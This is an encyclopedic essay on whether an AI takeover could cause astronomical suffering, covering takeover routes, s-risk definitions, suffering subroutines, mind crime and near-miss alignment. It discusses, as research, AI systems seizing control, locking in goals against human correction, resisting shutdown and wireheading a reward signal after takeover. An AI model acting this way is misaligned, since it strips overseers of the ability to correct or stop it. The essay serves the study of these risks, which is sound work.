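# AI Takeover as a Source of Astronomical Suffering

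## What permanent disempowerment and astronomical suffering mean

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain decisive control over the world without human consent. A minority of researchers think the result could be worse than human extinction, which most writers on the subject have treated as the worst possible outcome. They think a future under AI control could contain more suffering than Earth has seen in its whole history, much of it in minds that do not exist yet. On many moral views, such a future would be worse than an empty one. These researchers call this danger a suffering risk, or s-risk.

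Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, start from the idea that some fates are worse than death, such as long torture followed by death. In one survey they cite, a majority of seriously ill hospital patients said the same of depending on a feeding tube or being unable to get out of bed. Sotala and Gloor think a whole civilization could also meet a fate worse than extinction, largely because of how many minds it could contain. Published estimates suggest that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that a civilization could reach tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would far exceed all that in recorded history. Populations of that size would consist mainly of digital minds, which run on computers and might be conscious. The largest figures therefore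 depend on whether a computer can host a conscious mind, which DiGiovanni (2023), in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, acknowledges is an open philosophical dispute.

### Two routes to takeover

In the older account, AI agents seize power. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision. The worry is that a very capable agent, or a group of them, would quickly overpower human institutions because human control stood in the way of its goal. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) counts the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Joe Carlsmith among such accounts.

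*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control slowly, without anyone seizing power and with no single day marking the loss. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need humans to run them. People influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being hard to do without. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content. Once AI systems do the work, produce the culture and staff the ministries, that reason weakens, and votes and purchases also lose much of their influence.

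The drift could begin well before any AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in the everyday use of language models, predicts that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams outperform people working alone, and their output expresses systematically different values, important economic and cultural work would move away from human values even though humans would still nominally be doing it.

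Jedlička objects that the gradual accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies that notice a loss of control tend to fight about it, so a scenario in which catastrophe develops gradually without serious opposition leaves out most of what sociologists know about conflict. This is a good objection to the claim that the decline would be smooth. It is weaker as evidence about how the decline would end, because resistance can fail, and Jedlička claims only that the future could take more paths than these accounts allow.

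### Disempowerment without extinction

Either route could leave humans dead or alive. Permanent disempowerment, in which humans lose the ability to steer the future and cannot regain it, covers both cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes it from extinction, the disappearance of every living human. People could be numerous, healthy and rich and still be permanently disempowered. A catastrophe could also kill billions without permanently disempowering humanity, if the survivors rebuild and govern themselves.

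Extinction is also harder to explain than permanent disempowerment. People live all over the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so an AI that wrecked the world's institutions would still need some way to kill everyone who survived. But disempowerment is permanent only if humans have lost both meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and every realistic means of restoring it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to machines is not enough, because people often delegate decisions and take them back. A long period without control is not enough either. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must therefore explain why humans could not regain their influence.

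### Two definitions of an s-risk

Whether anyone suffers after a takeover is a separate question from whether humanity is permanently disempowered. Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering on a scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far.

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor use future suffering as their benchmark instead, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). (The Center is a research organisation that focuses mainly on s-risks.) They define s-risks as risks of events that produce suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means large relative to the suffering one should expect in the future. Expected suffering is the sum of the suffering in every possible future, with each amount multiplied by that future's probability. The sum includes only what Althaus and Gloor call action-relevant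 suffering, which DiGiovanni explains as suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control. It therefore excludes suffering on planets that nobody from Earth will ever reach or affect.

An event can be an s-risk under the historical definition but not under the forward-looking one. Let H be all the suffering in Earth's history. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the future contains 10¹² H of suffering that people could influence, and that otherwise it contains practically none. Expected suffering is then 10¹⁰ H. Now suppose an AI-run industry on a single planet would add 1,000 H by keeping a large population of digital workers in misery for some centuries. This easily meets Sotala and Gloor's definition, but it is only one ten-millionth of the expected total, so it is not an s-risk by Althaus and Gloor's definition.

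The forward-looking definition gives that callous-sounding verdict because it is meant to pick out the events where effort could change a large share of what is at stake. This makes its verdicts depend on forecasts. Two people who agree on every detail of an event may disagree about whether it is an s-risk because only one of them expects humanity to settle the galaxy. The historical yardstick does not depend on such forecasts, and general surveys such as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) use it.

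Grey and Segerie also treat s-risks as a special class of existential risks, which are threats that could permanently prevent humanity from reaching its full potential. Althaus and Gloor give a counterexample in their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, in which an event adds 10²⁵ unhappy individuals to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. They class this as an s-risk because the added suffering is immense, but it is hardly an existential catastrophe, since there would still be ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one.

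### Extinction and vast suffering vary separately

Humans may or may not survive, and vast suffering may or may not follow, so there are four combinations. The s-risks page on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk, gives an example of each. Its example of survival with vast suffering is an AI that fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering, but it is unclear whether humans survive in that case. The table replaces it with an example in which they clearly do, and follows LessWrong for the other three.

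| | Humans go extinct | Humans survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Vast suffering** | An AI wipes out humanity and then simulates many alien civilizations whose members suffer | An AI leaves humans in comfort on Earth and runs its industry elsewhere on enormous numbers of miserable digital minds |
| **No vast suffering** | An AI wipes out humanity and creates no suffering minds | An AI keeps humans as something like pets, limiting their growth without causing immense suffering |

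Suffering could continue after an AI killed every human, a possibility that is easy to overlook. An asteroid strike that caused human extinction might also end intelligent life from Earth, but an AI that did so would still exist and have goals to pursue, with a galaxy's worth of material available. Settling space gives control over the largest amount of resources, so, as the Center on Long-Term Risk essay points out, it is a useful step towards almost any goal a powerful system might have. The universe could therefore hold far more minds than it does now, including workers, simulated creatures and any others the AI had a use for. Some of these futures might contain no feeling beings, while others might contain unprecedented suffering. Earlier writers on AI risk tended to value all of them at zero, but Sotala and Gloor reply that on many value systems some are much worse than that.

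### Three kinds of suffering outcome

How far below depends on who suffers, how many suffer, and for how long. Sotala and Gloor sort the possibilities with a deliberately crude count that gives +1 to a predominantly happy life, −1 to a predominantly unhappy one, and 0 to a life that never begins.

In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, some fraction of the population at some time undergoes hellish suffering, and the population is so large that this fraction alone accounts for far more suffering than has occurred in Earth's history. For example, in a population of 10²⁰ where one person in a thousand is in torment and the rest live well, the overall balance is strongly positive, but 10¹⁷ people are in torment.

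In a *net suffering outcome*, people with predominantly unhappy lives outnumber people with predominantly happy ones at some point. Such an outcome could be temporary or involve a fairly small population. For example, a decade in which most of eight billion people were miserable would be a net suffering outcome but not an astronomical one.

A *pan-generational net suffering outcome* is one in which, of everyone who will ever live, more are unhappy than happy, even if some periods are good.

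A pan-generational outcome can occur even if the unhappy are never in the majority at any moment, because lives can differ in length. Suppose that there are always ten happy minds for each unhappy one, but that the happy lives last a century and the unhappy ones a year. Over a century, there would be ten happy lives for every hundred unhappy ones. This example is less contrived than it looks if the minds are digital, because an AI could start and delete them at will.

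One weakness of the count is that it ignores intensity. A mildly unhappy life and a life of torture both score −1, so a label such as "net" shows whether the balance is good or bad but very little about how good or bad it is. Moral theories also disagree about how much happiness, if any, could make up for any of these kinds of outcome.

### Suffering as a side effect and suffering on purpose

DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by cause, following a typology by the researcher Tobias Baumann. In an *incidental s-risk*, the suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. The nearest precedent is factory farming, where the goal is cheap meat. Meat producers killed about 70 billion land animals in 2020. An AI might cause such suffering through suffering subroutines, which are parts or servants of a larger AI system that suffer while doing their tasks. It might also do so through mind crime, which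 is harm to conscious beings inside the AI's own computations, such as simulated people.

In an *agential s-risk*, an agent causes the suffering on purpose. The agent may want the suffering for its own sake, like a sadist or a ruler who believes wrongdoers deserve unlimited torment. It may also use suffering to get something else, as when one AI threatens to create suffering minds to extract concessions from another AI that cares about them.

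One way to distinguish incidental from agential s-risks is to ask whether the actor would accept a painless alternative at the same price. A meat producer who is indifferent to animals would accept it, but someone making a threat would not, because a threat to do something harmless has no force. Technology that makes painless methods cheap could therefore remove many incidental s-risks while leaving the agential ones in place.

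DiGiovanni's typology also includes *natural s-risks*, in which no agent intervenes. Its example is animal life on other planets, which could suffer from predation and disease as animals on Earth do. A takeover matters here mainly because it would determine who, if anyone, could help.

### Why AI control could last

Human regimes end partly because rulers die and their successors want other things. The argument that AI rule might not end is that an AI, unlike a human ruler, would have reason to keep its goal unchanged and could make copies of itself.

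Steve Omohundro set out the argument about goals in 2008, and *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) illustrates it with a superintelligent AI whose goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible. If something prompts this AI to consider preserving ecosystems instead, it judges the switch by its only standard, which is how many paperclips would result. A version of itself devoted to ecosystems would make fewer, so it keeps its goal. More generally, an agent with goal *u* that considers adopting goal *v* compares how much *u* it can expect with and without the change, and does not consider how much *v* the change would produce.

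Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out the argument formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* for reinforcement-learning agents, which select actions to maximise a reward. They found that it holds only if the agent anticipates the effects of changing itself and scores the future by its present utility function, the numerical statement of its goal. An agent that scored each future by whatever goal it would have by then would have a reason to adopt a goal that is trivially easy to achieve. There are also strategic exceptions, such as the case in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) of an agent that rewrites its goals so that it always honours contracts, because other agents will then be more willing to make deals with it.

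Two recent papers criticise related arguments about self-preservation and power. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals but not its goals as a whole. For example, if an AI aims both to finish a task and to defer to its operators, resisting shutdown would help it finish the task but conflict with deferring. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises a formal argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues that agents tend to avoid shutdown. It objects, among other things, that what most rearrangements of an agent's values would favour is little evidence of how that particular agent will behave.

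These objections weaken the claim that AI systems in general will resist human control. They apply less to claims about what happens after a takeover, because an AI that has already taken over the world evidently did not value deference to humans enough to refrain. An AI with mixed goals could still allow some room for revision afterwards.

Software can be copied exactly and easily, and an exact copy has the same goals as the original, so an AI regime would not face a succession problem and could survive the loss of any one machine. DiGiovanni concludes that the first AI able both to defeat its competitors and to lock in its goals against human interference could begin a *persistent state*, which the world does not leave for a very long time, if ever. Gradual disempowerment would have to become permanent in another way. If humans had already lost the institutions and economic power with which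 they might retake control, their disempowerment could last without any AI guarding a fixed goal. This is harder to show, and Jedlička's point about resistance matters most here.

A permanent regime would not necessarily be cruel. Sotala and Gloor observe that a superintelligent AI that ruled alone could also prevent almost any outcome, including astronomical suffering, if doing so served its goals. This is why it matters what those goals will be. Alignment work is research meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. Suffering-focused work is work that people choose because it lowers the chance or severity of s-risks, whether or not it prevents a takeover.

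How the two compare depends on the alternatives to takeover. An AI indifferent to suffering might take control, or one that almost shares human values might. Several AIs might fight over the world, or humans might stay in charge and have powerful AI to use. Each scenario has a range of possible outcomes, and a small chance of enormous suffering can add more to the expected total than all the other outcomes combined. If human rule had a one in a thousand chance of producing 10¹² H, and takeover had a one in ten chance of producing 10⁹ H, human rule would involve ten times the expected suffering, although takeover would be a hundred times as likely to end badly. Nobody has measured the real figures, and researchers who accept every definition above still give opposite answers about which route to the future carries the most expected suffering, which is the question that matters most for deciding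 what to do.

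## The view that an indifferent AI would cause suffering as a by-product

A misaligned AI could cause astronomical suffering even if it is indifferent, meaning that its goals give no weight to suffering, for or against. This is the simplest account of how a takeover might turn out worse than extinction. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser. Although paperclips feel nothing, the AI might build and run systems that suffer in order to make them.

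Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, set out the argument, and Sotala and Gloor reprinted parts of it a year later. The two papers should therefore count as one voice and not as two that happen to agree. In outline, the argument is this:

1. An AI with stable goals gains control of vast resources.
2. To pursue its goals, it needs work done and it needs information about the world.
3. For some of that work or information, the cheapest means includes minds that suffer.
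4. Nothing in the AI's goals counts against using those minds.
5. So the AI creates them, and with a galaxy's resources it can create a great many.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) argues that even an AI with a modest goal, such as protecting the White House, would seek a galaxy's resources if it were a maximiser, a system that looks for the best option and does not stop at a good one. An AI that was 99.99% sure of having achieved such a goal might still use a whole galaxy's computing power to raise the figure to 99.991%. The essay argues that powerful AIs will behave like this because chess programs look for the best move they can find, not just a pretty good one. But its main examples of progress in AI were programs that play games, and it is much less clear that systems trained in other ways would maximise anything.

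An AI that settles space needs factories, spacecraft and defences, and workers to run them. The essay compares this to the Manhattan Project, which had its own sites and employed tens of thousands of people. A superintelligent AI would probably not enslave humans for this work, because it could design other AIs for each job. It might also build planet-sized computers, because it would want an accurate picture of the universe.

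Most of the dispute is over whether using minds that suffer would sometimes be the most efficient way for an AI to achieve its goals. Gloor points out that evolution has produced many minds that can suffer, which he takes as weak evidence that some of the easiest ways to build a mind also give it the capacity to suffer.

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala contrasts human civilization with an AI regime that has no restraint on causing suffering. People will cause serious suffering when that is the easiest way to get what they want, but many of them dislike doing so, and some work hard to reform practices such as factory farming. If the AI in charge had nothing like empathy, nobody with any power would be trying to reduce the suffering. Sotala and Gloor add that humans evolved empathy for reasons that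 may not apply to a superintelligence ruling alone.

Suppose a job takes *p* resources when done with a mind that suffers, and at least *n* when done without suffering. An agent that cares about suffering uses the painful method only if *p* + *w* < *n*, where *w* is the extra resources it would use to avoid the pain. For an indifferent AI, *w* is zero, so, as Gloor says, even the slightest benefit to the AI's objectives would be enough for it to cause suffering. By the same rule, an indifferent AI creates no suffering if the painless method takes even slightly fewer resources.

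### Suffering subroutines

In programming, a subroutine is a set of instructions for one task, such as sorting a list. In Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines*, the essayist Brian Tomasik extends the term to any part of a larger system that takes in inputs, processes them and acts as though it had a goal. By this definition, a government department and a player on a football team are both subroutines. People who use the phrase "suffering subroutine" usually mean components too simple to advocate for themselves.

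The phrase covers a wide range of things, from workers, such as a robot that learns, plans and avoids damage, to simple processes, such as a program that writes some data to a disk and stops.

Pain guides animals' behaviour, and Sotala and Gloor think it might be the simplest way to do so, because evolution found it. An AI might build workers that feel pain if this were the most efficient way to make them do their jobs. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay adds that sentience seems to go with intelligence and learning, which workers in space would need.

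Sotala and Gloor also suggest why the workers might have bad experiences without good ones to compensate. They borrow the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's hypothesis that negative emotions trigger specific responses, while positive emotions encourage more open-ended behavior. Fear makes an animal flee, and disgust makes it get rid of something. Joy makes it play, which over time builds its strength, skills and friendships. An AI that ran its workers as a command economy would want the specific responses, but might have little use for workers who gathered friends and resources of their own. It might therefore build them with fear and disgust and hardly any joy.

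This is an ingenious guess about machine design, but it is based on a hypothesis about human psychology. An engineer who wants a robot to back away from a fire can program it to back away. Fredrickson's hypothesis may explain the purpose of fear in humans, but it gives a designer no reason to make the robot feel fear as well.

Tomasik thinks simpler subroutines differ from humans only in degree, so he is open to the idea that even quite simple programs have something slightly like experience. *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), an earlier essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives news reporting and automated stock trading as examples of present-day systems that people might consider at least somewhat conscious.

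It is hard to know how to count such experiences. Tomasik imagines 20 processes that write to the same region of a disk, one after another. Each "wants" its own pattern of bits to stay there, and later processes overwrite 19 of the 20 patterns, so 19 preferences are frustrated. But one could just as well say that all 20 processes want the disk to hold some pattern, and then every preference is satisfied until the disk fails. Tomasik says he is very undecided about how much moral weight such things deserve.

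Tomasik points out that if simple processes did matter, almost any computation would involve some suffering, so the total amount of computing in the future might predict suffering better than the kindness of whoever is in charge. He suggests that a paradise of simulated, blissful humans could contain more suffering subroutines than galaxies full of paperclip factories, because a human brain has more intelligent parts than a fairly monolithic factory. A case against takeover in particular therefore has to rest mainly on more complex minds, which a humane civilization could recognise and protect.

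### Mind crime

Nick Bostrom proposed the term mind crime in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Arbital's *Mindcrime* lists three ways it might happen. An AI's best model of a human might be so detailed that the model is itself a person. An AI might simulate whole alien civilizations, including their conscious members. Or the most efficient design for part of the AI's own mind might be a smaller mind. The third possibility is the same as a suffering subroutine, but the first two add the possibility of suffering as a side effect of research.

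Simulated humans could be useful to an AI for studying psychology and sociology. Sotala and Gloor describe Bostrom's scenario, in which an AI creates simulations of people detailed enough to be conscious, places them in various situations to see what they do, and destroys them afterwards. An AI could do this on a small scale without a takeover, even if it were confined to a single data centre.

An AI would have the most reason to predict human behavior before it took over, while people could still stop it, but it would then have only a tiny fraction of the computing power it might have later. After a takeover, it would have less need to know how people behave, and little need if they were all dead. Simulated humans are therefore a less likely source of astronomical suffering than they first appear.

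Simulations of evolution are a more durable worry. An AI expanding into space would have reason to estimate how likely it is to meet other civilizations, what they would value, and whether they will have built AIs. Earth offers only one example of how intelligent life arises. Gloor suggests that an AI might therefore simulate Darwinian evolution many times in planet-sized computers, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay describes it varying the starting conditions of each planet. If the simulations were detailed enough to contain sentient animals, those animals would suffer hunger, disease and predation over millions of simulated years.

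An AI that simulated suffering minds as a threat would be causing an agential s-risk, not an incidental one.

### Why an AI with modest goals might be worse

Suffering is not part of the AI's ultimate goal in any of these scenarios. Gloor therefore concludes that if the harm comes from workers and research, the AI to fear most is the one that can devote the most resources to them, which may be an AI whose goals are easy to satisfy.

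He contrasts a paperclip maximiser with a "paperclip protector", an idea he credits to Carl Shulman, which cares only about keeping one paperclip safe. Any resources the maximiser uses for simulations are no longer available for making paperclips. The protector already has its paperclip, so it can use all its resources to make that paperclip slightly safer.

A toy model illustrates the difference. Suppose an AI has *R* units of resources and spends *s* of them on research and defence, which leaves a 1/*s* chance that something destroys its whole project. The maximiser turns the rest into paperclips, and the expected number, (*R* − *s*)(1 − 1/*s*), is largest when *s* is the square root of *R*. With 10¹² units, the maximiser therefore spends a million. The protector's only goal is to minimise 1/*s*, so it spends all 10¹². If suffering were proportional to this spending, the protector would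 cause a million times as much.

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning needs only a protector with an odd combination of traits, in that its goal is easy to achieve but it never stops taking precautions. An AI that stopped once its paperclip was safe enough would leave most of the galaxy alone, and might cause less suffering than either AI in the model. The maximiser is not harmless either, since even a millionth of a galaxy provides a lot of computing power.

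Gloor took the protector seriously because of wireheading, in which an AI trained to maximise a reward signal takes control of the signal and sets it to the maximum. A clever AI might wait to do this until it had taken over the world, so that nobody could switch the signal off. It would then do almost nothing except guard the signal for ever, using all the resources it could get. He therefore suggested that safety work on reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward, might be especially valuable for reducing suffering.

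He also mentions the complication that an AI with spare resources should be easy to bargain with. Other AIs could offer it something in return for helping with their goals, so it might end up acting rather like a maximiser after all. Whether that would be an improvement depends on the other AIs.

### How large the numbers could be

Bostrom divided the computing that a star's energy could power by the computing that a human brain performs, and estimated that one star could support 10²⁵ minds. If an AI ran that many minds around one star and only one in a billion of them suffered, 10¹⁶ minds would be suffering at once. That would be 100,000 for each of the about 10¹¹ humans who have ever been born.

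The comparison with humans makes the argument look slightly stronger than it is. Sotala and Gloor's definition of an s-risk refers to all suffering on Earth, and most of the animals that have lived and died here were not human. At the 2020 rate, meat producers would need about 140,000 years to kill 10¹⁶ land animals, but wild animals have existed for hundreds of millions of years. If very small animals can suffer, the 10¹⁶ sufferers around one star might be too few to meet the definition, but a galaxy with 10¹¹ such stars would have 10²⁷.

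Some of the assumptions behind these figures matter more than others. If one in a trillion minds suffered instead of one in a billion, there would still be a hundred times as many sufferers around one star as humans ever born. But the 10²⁵ is a capacity, the number of human-sized minds that would fit if the star's energy went into running them. A paperclip maximiser would use most of that energy for something else. If it ran one millionth as many minds, and one in a billion suffered, the number of sufferers around one star would fall from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁰, which is fewer than the number of humans ever born, though a galaxy of such stars would still contain 10²¹.

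The total would be zero, however many stars there are, if computers cannot host minds that suffer or if suffering is never part of the most efficient way to do anything. The "one in a billion" figure is also misleading because it implies that suffering would occur at random, like a rare manufacturing defect. An AI that chose its methods for efficiency would use a painful design wherever that design was best for the job. The number of suffering minds could therefore be millions or billions of times higher if a painful design were best for a common job, or zero if painful designs were never best.

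So the share of minds that suffer is likely to be either zero or much larger than one in a billion. This fits the view in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that most future suffering will probably come from a few rare scenarios in which things go very wrong, just as most war deaths come from a few very large wars. The important number is therefore the probability that painful methods would be efficient for something an AI does on a large scale, not the size of the population.

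The count also leaves out happy minds. Sotala and Gloor describe Shulman's argument that an advanced civilization might devote some of its resources to producing as much pleasure as possible, and that even a slight bias towards kindness would then lead to more pleasure than suffering. This offers little reassurance about an indifferent AI, which has no such bias. Some of its workers might be happy by chance, and on many moral views that would count for something.

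### Would efficient machines need pain?

Methods that cause suffering may simply be inefficient. Sotala and Gloor cite a 2017 essay by West, who argues that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". On this view, people will give up factory farming once growing meat from cells becomes cheaper. Machines have already reduced the demand for slaves and forced labour. An indifferent AI would have no more desire to cause suffering than a farmer has, and it would be much better at inventing alternatives.

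But laziness also led to factory farming. The most efficient method has sometimes been kinder than the one before it and sometimes much crueller, and West accepts that the argument does not rule out massive future suffering. Human consciences have sometimes reduced suffering when efficiency did not, but under an indifferent AI, only efficiency could do so.

Gloor appeals to evolution as evidence about whether suffering would be part of an efficient design, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's own essay gives a good reason to be careful with that appeal. It argues that AI could far surpass the human brain because natural selection can only modify what already exists, step by step, and so gets stuck with designs that are only locally best. If so, the fact that animals feel pain shows that evolution could produce pain, but not that pain is the most efficient option for a designer starting from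 scratch. The essay makes a similar point about speed, where rockets are far faster than peregrine falcons and are not based on their design.

Digital workers could also avoid some problems that animals have. An animal has to learn about danger during its own life, with a body it cannot replace. The AI could make exact copies of a digital worker that had already learned, and start another copy if one were destroyed.

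For minds that resemble human ones, the risk of suffering depends on which moods make them work well. Bostrom points out that happy minds may not be the most productive in all conditions. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written at length about an economy of emulated brains, expects them to work most of the time and to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that his prediction relies on economic pressure favoring well-being, and that he gives no reason to expect a happy future if it does not.

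*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a relevant fictional case, although the paper is about how human companies might mistreat digital minds. A company builds an emulated brain called Emma and finds that, for many bureaucratic tasks, she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation. This part of the case supports Hanson. But to give Emma the right goals, the company makes her feel stress, anxiety or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it.

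The story shows that a contented worker may have a terrible history, though it is not evidence about real systems. If an AI trained one worker painfully and then made a trillion contented copies, the suffering would not grow with the number of copies. But if each worker had to keep learning from its mistakes, and learning hurt, the suffering would increase with the size of the workforce. How much suffering a takeover produced might then depend on how often the AI's workers needed retraining.

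Some painless designs may also work just as well. Sotala and Gloor mention the philosopher David Pearce's idea of minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would move towards greater pleasure and away from lesser pleasure without ever suffering. Nobody has shown that such minds could do every job. If they could do most jobs nearly as efficiently, an AI with even a slight preference against suffering would choose them. Gloor discusses a related case, an AI that wants to simulate as much happiness as possible but is willing to cooperate with people who want less suffering. He thinks it might be able to avoid most of the suffering it would otherwise cause by giving up no more than, say, 15% of the happiness. He offers the figure only as an illustration, but it helps explain why he thinks preventing the worst outcomes could be much easier than getting an AI's values entirely right.

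These arguments make it doubtful that pain would be efficient in general, but they are weaker evidence that it would never be efficient. A galaxy-wide economy would include many kinds of job, and the suffering could be vast even if a painful method were the most efficient one for only a few common jobs.

### Would the simulations last?

Simulations raise a separate doubt, because an AI has no reason to keep one running after it has its answer. If it simulated a million people for a week of experienced time each and then deleted them, the total would be about 19,000 years of experience. This could be a horrible crime, but it would be far too small to count as an s-risk. The suffering would be astronomical only if the AI ran far more simulations or ran them for far longer.

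Deleting a simulation stops the suffering in it but doesn't undo what has already happened. This matters most for simulations of evolution. Let *H* again be all the suffering in Earth's history. A simulation that repeated that history, with every animal simulated in enough detail to feel what the original felt, would also contain *H*. A thousand such runs would contain 1,000 *H*, even if the AI deleted each one as soon as it ended.

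But an AI might not need to simulate every animal in that much detail. It might be able to learn how often intelligent life appears and what it tends to value by tracking populations, climates and genes, without simulating what each fish went through. Weather forecasters, similarly, do not simulate every molecule of air. An AI that wanted to save computing power would use the coarsest model that gave a reliable answer, and that model might contain no minds at all. Gloor himself lists running fewer and less detailed simulations among the ways an AI could reduce suffering without giving up much.

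An AI may also stop needing simulations. It can store a result and send it to all its colonies, so it doesn't have to repeat the experiment around every star. The exception is the paperclip protector, which would always have resources left for one more experiment. Each colony, however, needs its own workers for as long as there is work to do, so for other AIs, workers seem to be the more lasting source of suffering, if they can suffer.

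### Can a digital mind suffer?

*How to deal with risks of AI suffering* (2023) defines suffering as a conscious experience that feels sufficiently bad. A machine that avoids damage suffers only if it has conscious experience and that experience is unpleasant.

Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* states an assumption that most of this literature makes, which philosophers call substrate-independence. On this view, a system with the right computational structure can be conscious whether it is made of neurons or silicon chips. The 10²⁵ estimate treats a brain's worth of computing as enough for a mind, so it depends on this assumption.

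The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay argues that most positions in the philosophy of mind leave room for digital suffering. Functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does, implies that digital minds could matter morally. The essay says the same of eliminativism, which denies that consciousness involves anything to explain beyond such functions. Even philosophers such as David Chalmers, who think that consciousness cannot be reduced to anything else, hold views that would allow for sentient computers in some circumstances. The essay also describes a hypothetical robot controlled by a perfect emulation of a human brain. The robot would plead for its life exactly as a person would, and it is hard to say what would justify ignoring it.

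The philosopher John Searle disagreed, holding that a machine could have exactly the same causal organisation as a human and still lack consciousness because it was made of the wrong material. Many philosophers find this view implausible, but *How to deal with risks of AI suffering* points out that no experiment could refute it, since the machine would behave exactly as a conscious one would.

People who accept that a computer could be conscious still disagree about whether it must match a brain neuron by neuron or only handle information in a roughly similar way. Few people think that a giant table listing a response to every possible input would be conscious, even if it behaved just like a human, so what happens inside a machine matters. Two machines could behave identically but differ in how closely they resemble a brain, so watching them would not settle whether they are conscious.

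Some philosophers hold that a state is conscious only if the mind that has it can report it, reason with it or act on it, while others think parts of a mind can have experiences that the larger mind knows nothing about. Tomasik illustrates the second view with a thought experiment in which the citizens of China use telephones to imitate a brain. The imitated brain might be relaxed and happy while the citizens were exhausted and miserable. Similarly, an AI could be unaware that its parts were suffering, and an indifferent AI would have no reason to find out.

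The table gives a rough idea of what follows from four views about what consciousness depends on.

| What consciousness depends on | Detailed simulations of humans and animals | Specially designed AI workers | Simple processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological material | Cannot suffer | Cannot suffer | Cannot suffer |
| Processing that matches a brain in fine detail | Could suffer | Could suffer only if modelled closely on brains | Cannot suffer |
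| Processing that resembles a brain's in broad outline | Could suffer | Could suffer if they share that outline | Almost certainly cannot suffer |
| Any goal-directed processing, to some degree | Could suffer | Could suffer | Could suffer very slightly |

Detailed brain simulations are the digital minds whose capacity to suffer is easiest to defend, but an AI might have little use for them once it had answered its questions. It would always have a use for workers, but those it designed from scratch might have little in common with any brain, which would make their capacity to suffer harder to defend. Sotala and Gloor accept that much depends on which processes can suffer. The simpler these processes are, the more likely an indifferent AI is to create them by accident. If suffering requires something specific, such as the kind of self-model that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed,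 it may be much rarer.

*How to deal with risks of AI suffering* argues that science is unlikely to settle soon whether a given machine is conscious. Researchers disagree about which theory of consciousness is correct. Most of the theories are too vague to apply to a particular machine, and on some obvious readings the most prominent ones imply that networks of fewer than ten units are conscious, which hardly anyone believes. Even a theory that was right about humans might be wrong about machines, since there may be more than one way to be conscious.

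Behaviour is not much better as evidence. When an injured animal learns to avoid whatever hurt it, people have some reason to infer that it felt pain, because it shares part of its evolutionary history and biology with humans, which machines do not. An engineer can also usually build a trivial program that shows a proposed sign of consciousness without being conscious. Language models pose a similar problem because they learn from human writing and can describe pain fluently whether or not they feel any. The paper concludes that there is no checklist of credible indicators to apply to them, and that people rely on intuition. In 2023, most people's intuition was that language models were not sentient.

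Nobody knows how to estimate the remaining probability, but it would be a mistake to treat it as zero. Suppose there is a 10% chance that digital workers can suffer, and a 1% chance that, if they can, an AI would find it efficient to make at least one in a billion of them suffer. The expected number of sufferers around a star with 10²⁵ such workers would then be at least 10¹³, about a hundred for every human ever born. These probabilities are made up, but a sceptic would have to be very confident in much lower ones for the risk to be negligible across a galaxy.

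The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay goes further, saying that unless we are very confident that digital minds cannot suffer, we should believe that most expected future suffering lies in futures where superintelligent AI settles space. That may be right, but in some of those futures the AI does what humans want. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* lists uncontrolled misaligned AI as one of three sources of AI-driven suffering, alongside human misuse of AI and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. Digital minds could exist in large numbers in any of these futures, and if they can suffer under an indifferent AI, they can suffer under a human government too. The difference after a takeover by an indifferent AI is that no one in power would object to their suffering.

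## The view that a nearly aligned AI is worse than an indifferent one

In an essay on near misses for the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik disputes the view that an AI becomes safer as its goals get closer to human ones. That view is intuitive because an AI that cared even a little about suffering would have some reason to avoid it. Tomasik uses "near miss" to mean an alignment attempt that almost succeeds but produces great suffering because of a small error.

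Human values occupy a very small part of the range of goals an AI could have, and most of the other goals have nothing to do with minds. As developers move an AI's goals towards what people care about, the AI becomes more likely to want a universe full of creatures that humans would sympathise with. If it is slightly wrong about how those creatures' lives should go, the error will affect all of them. DiGiovanni similarly argues that most failures in training would leave an AI that ignores suffering, but an attempt that nearly works makes suffering highly relevant to the AI's decisions, so one more error could lead the AI to promote it.

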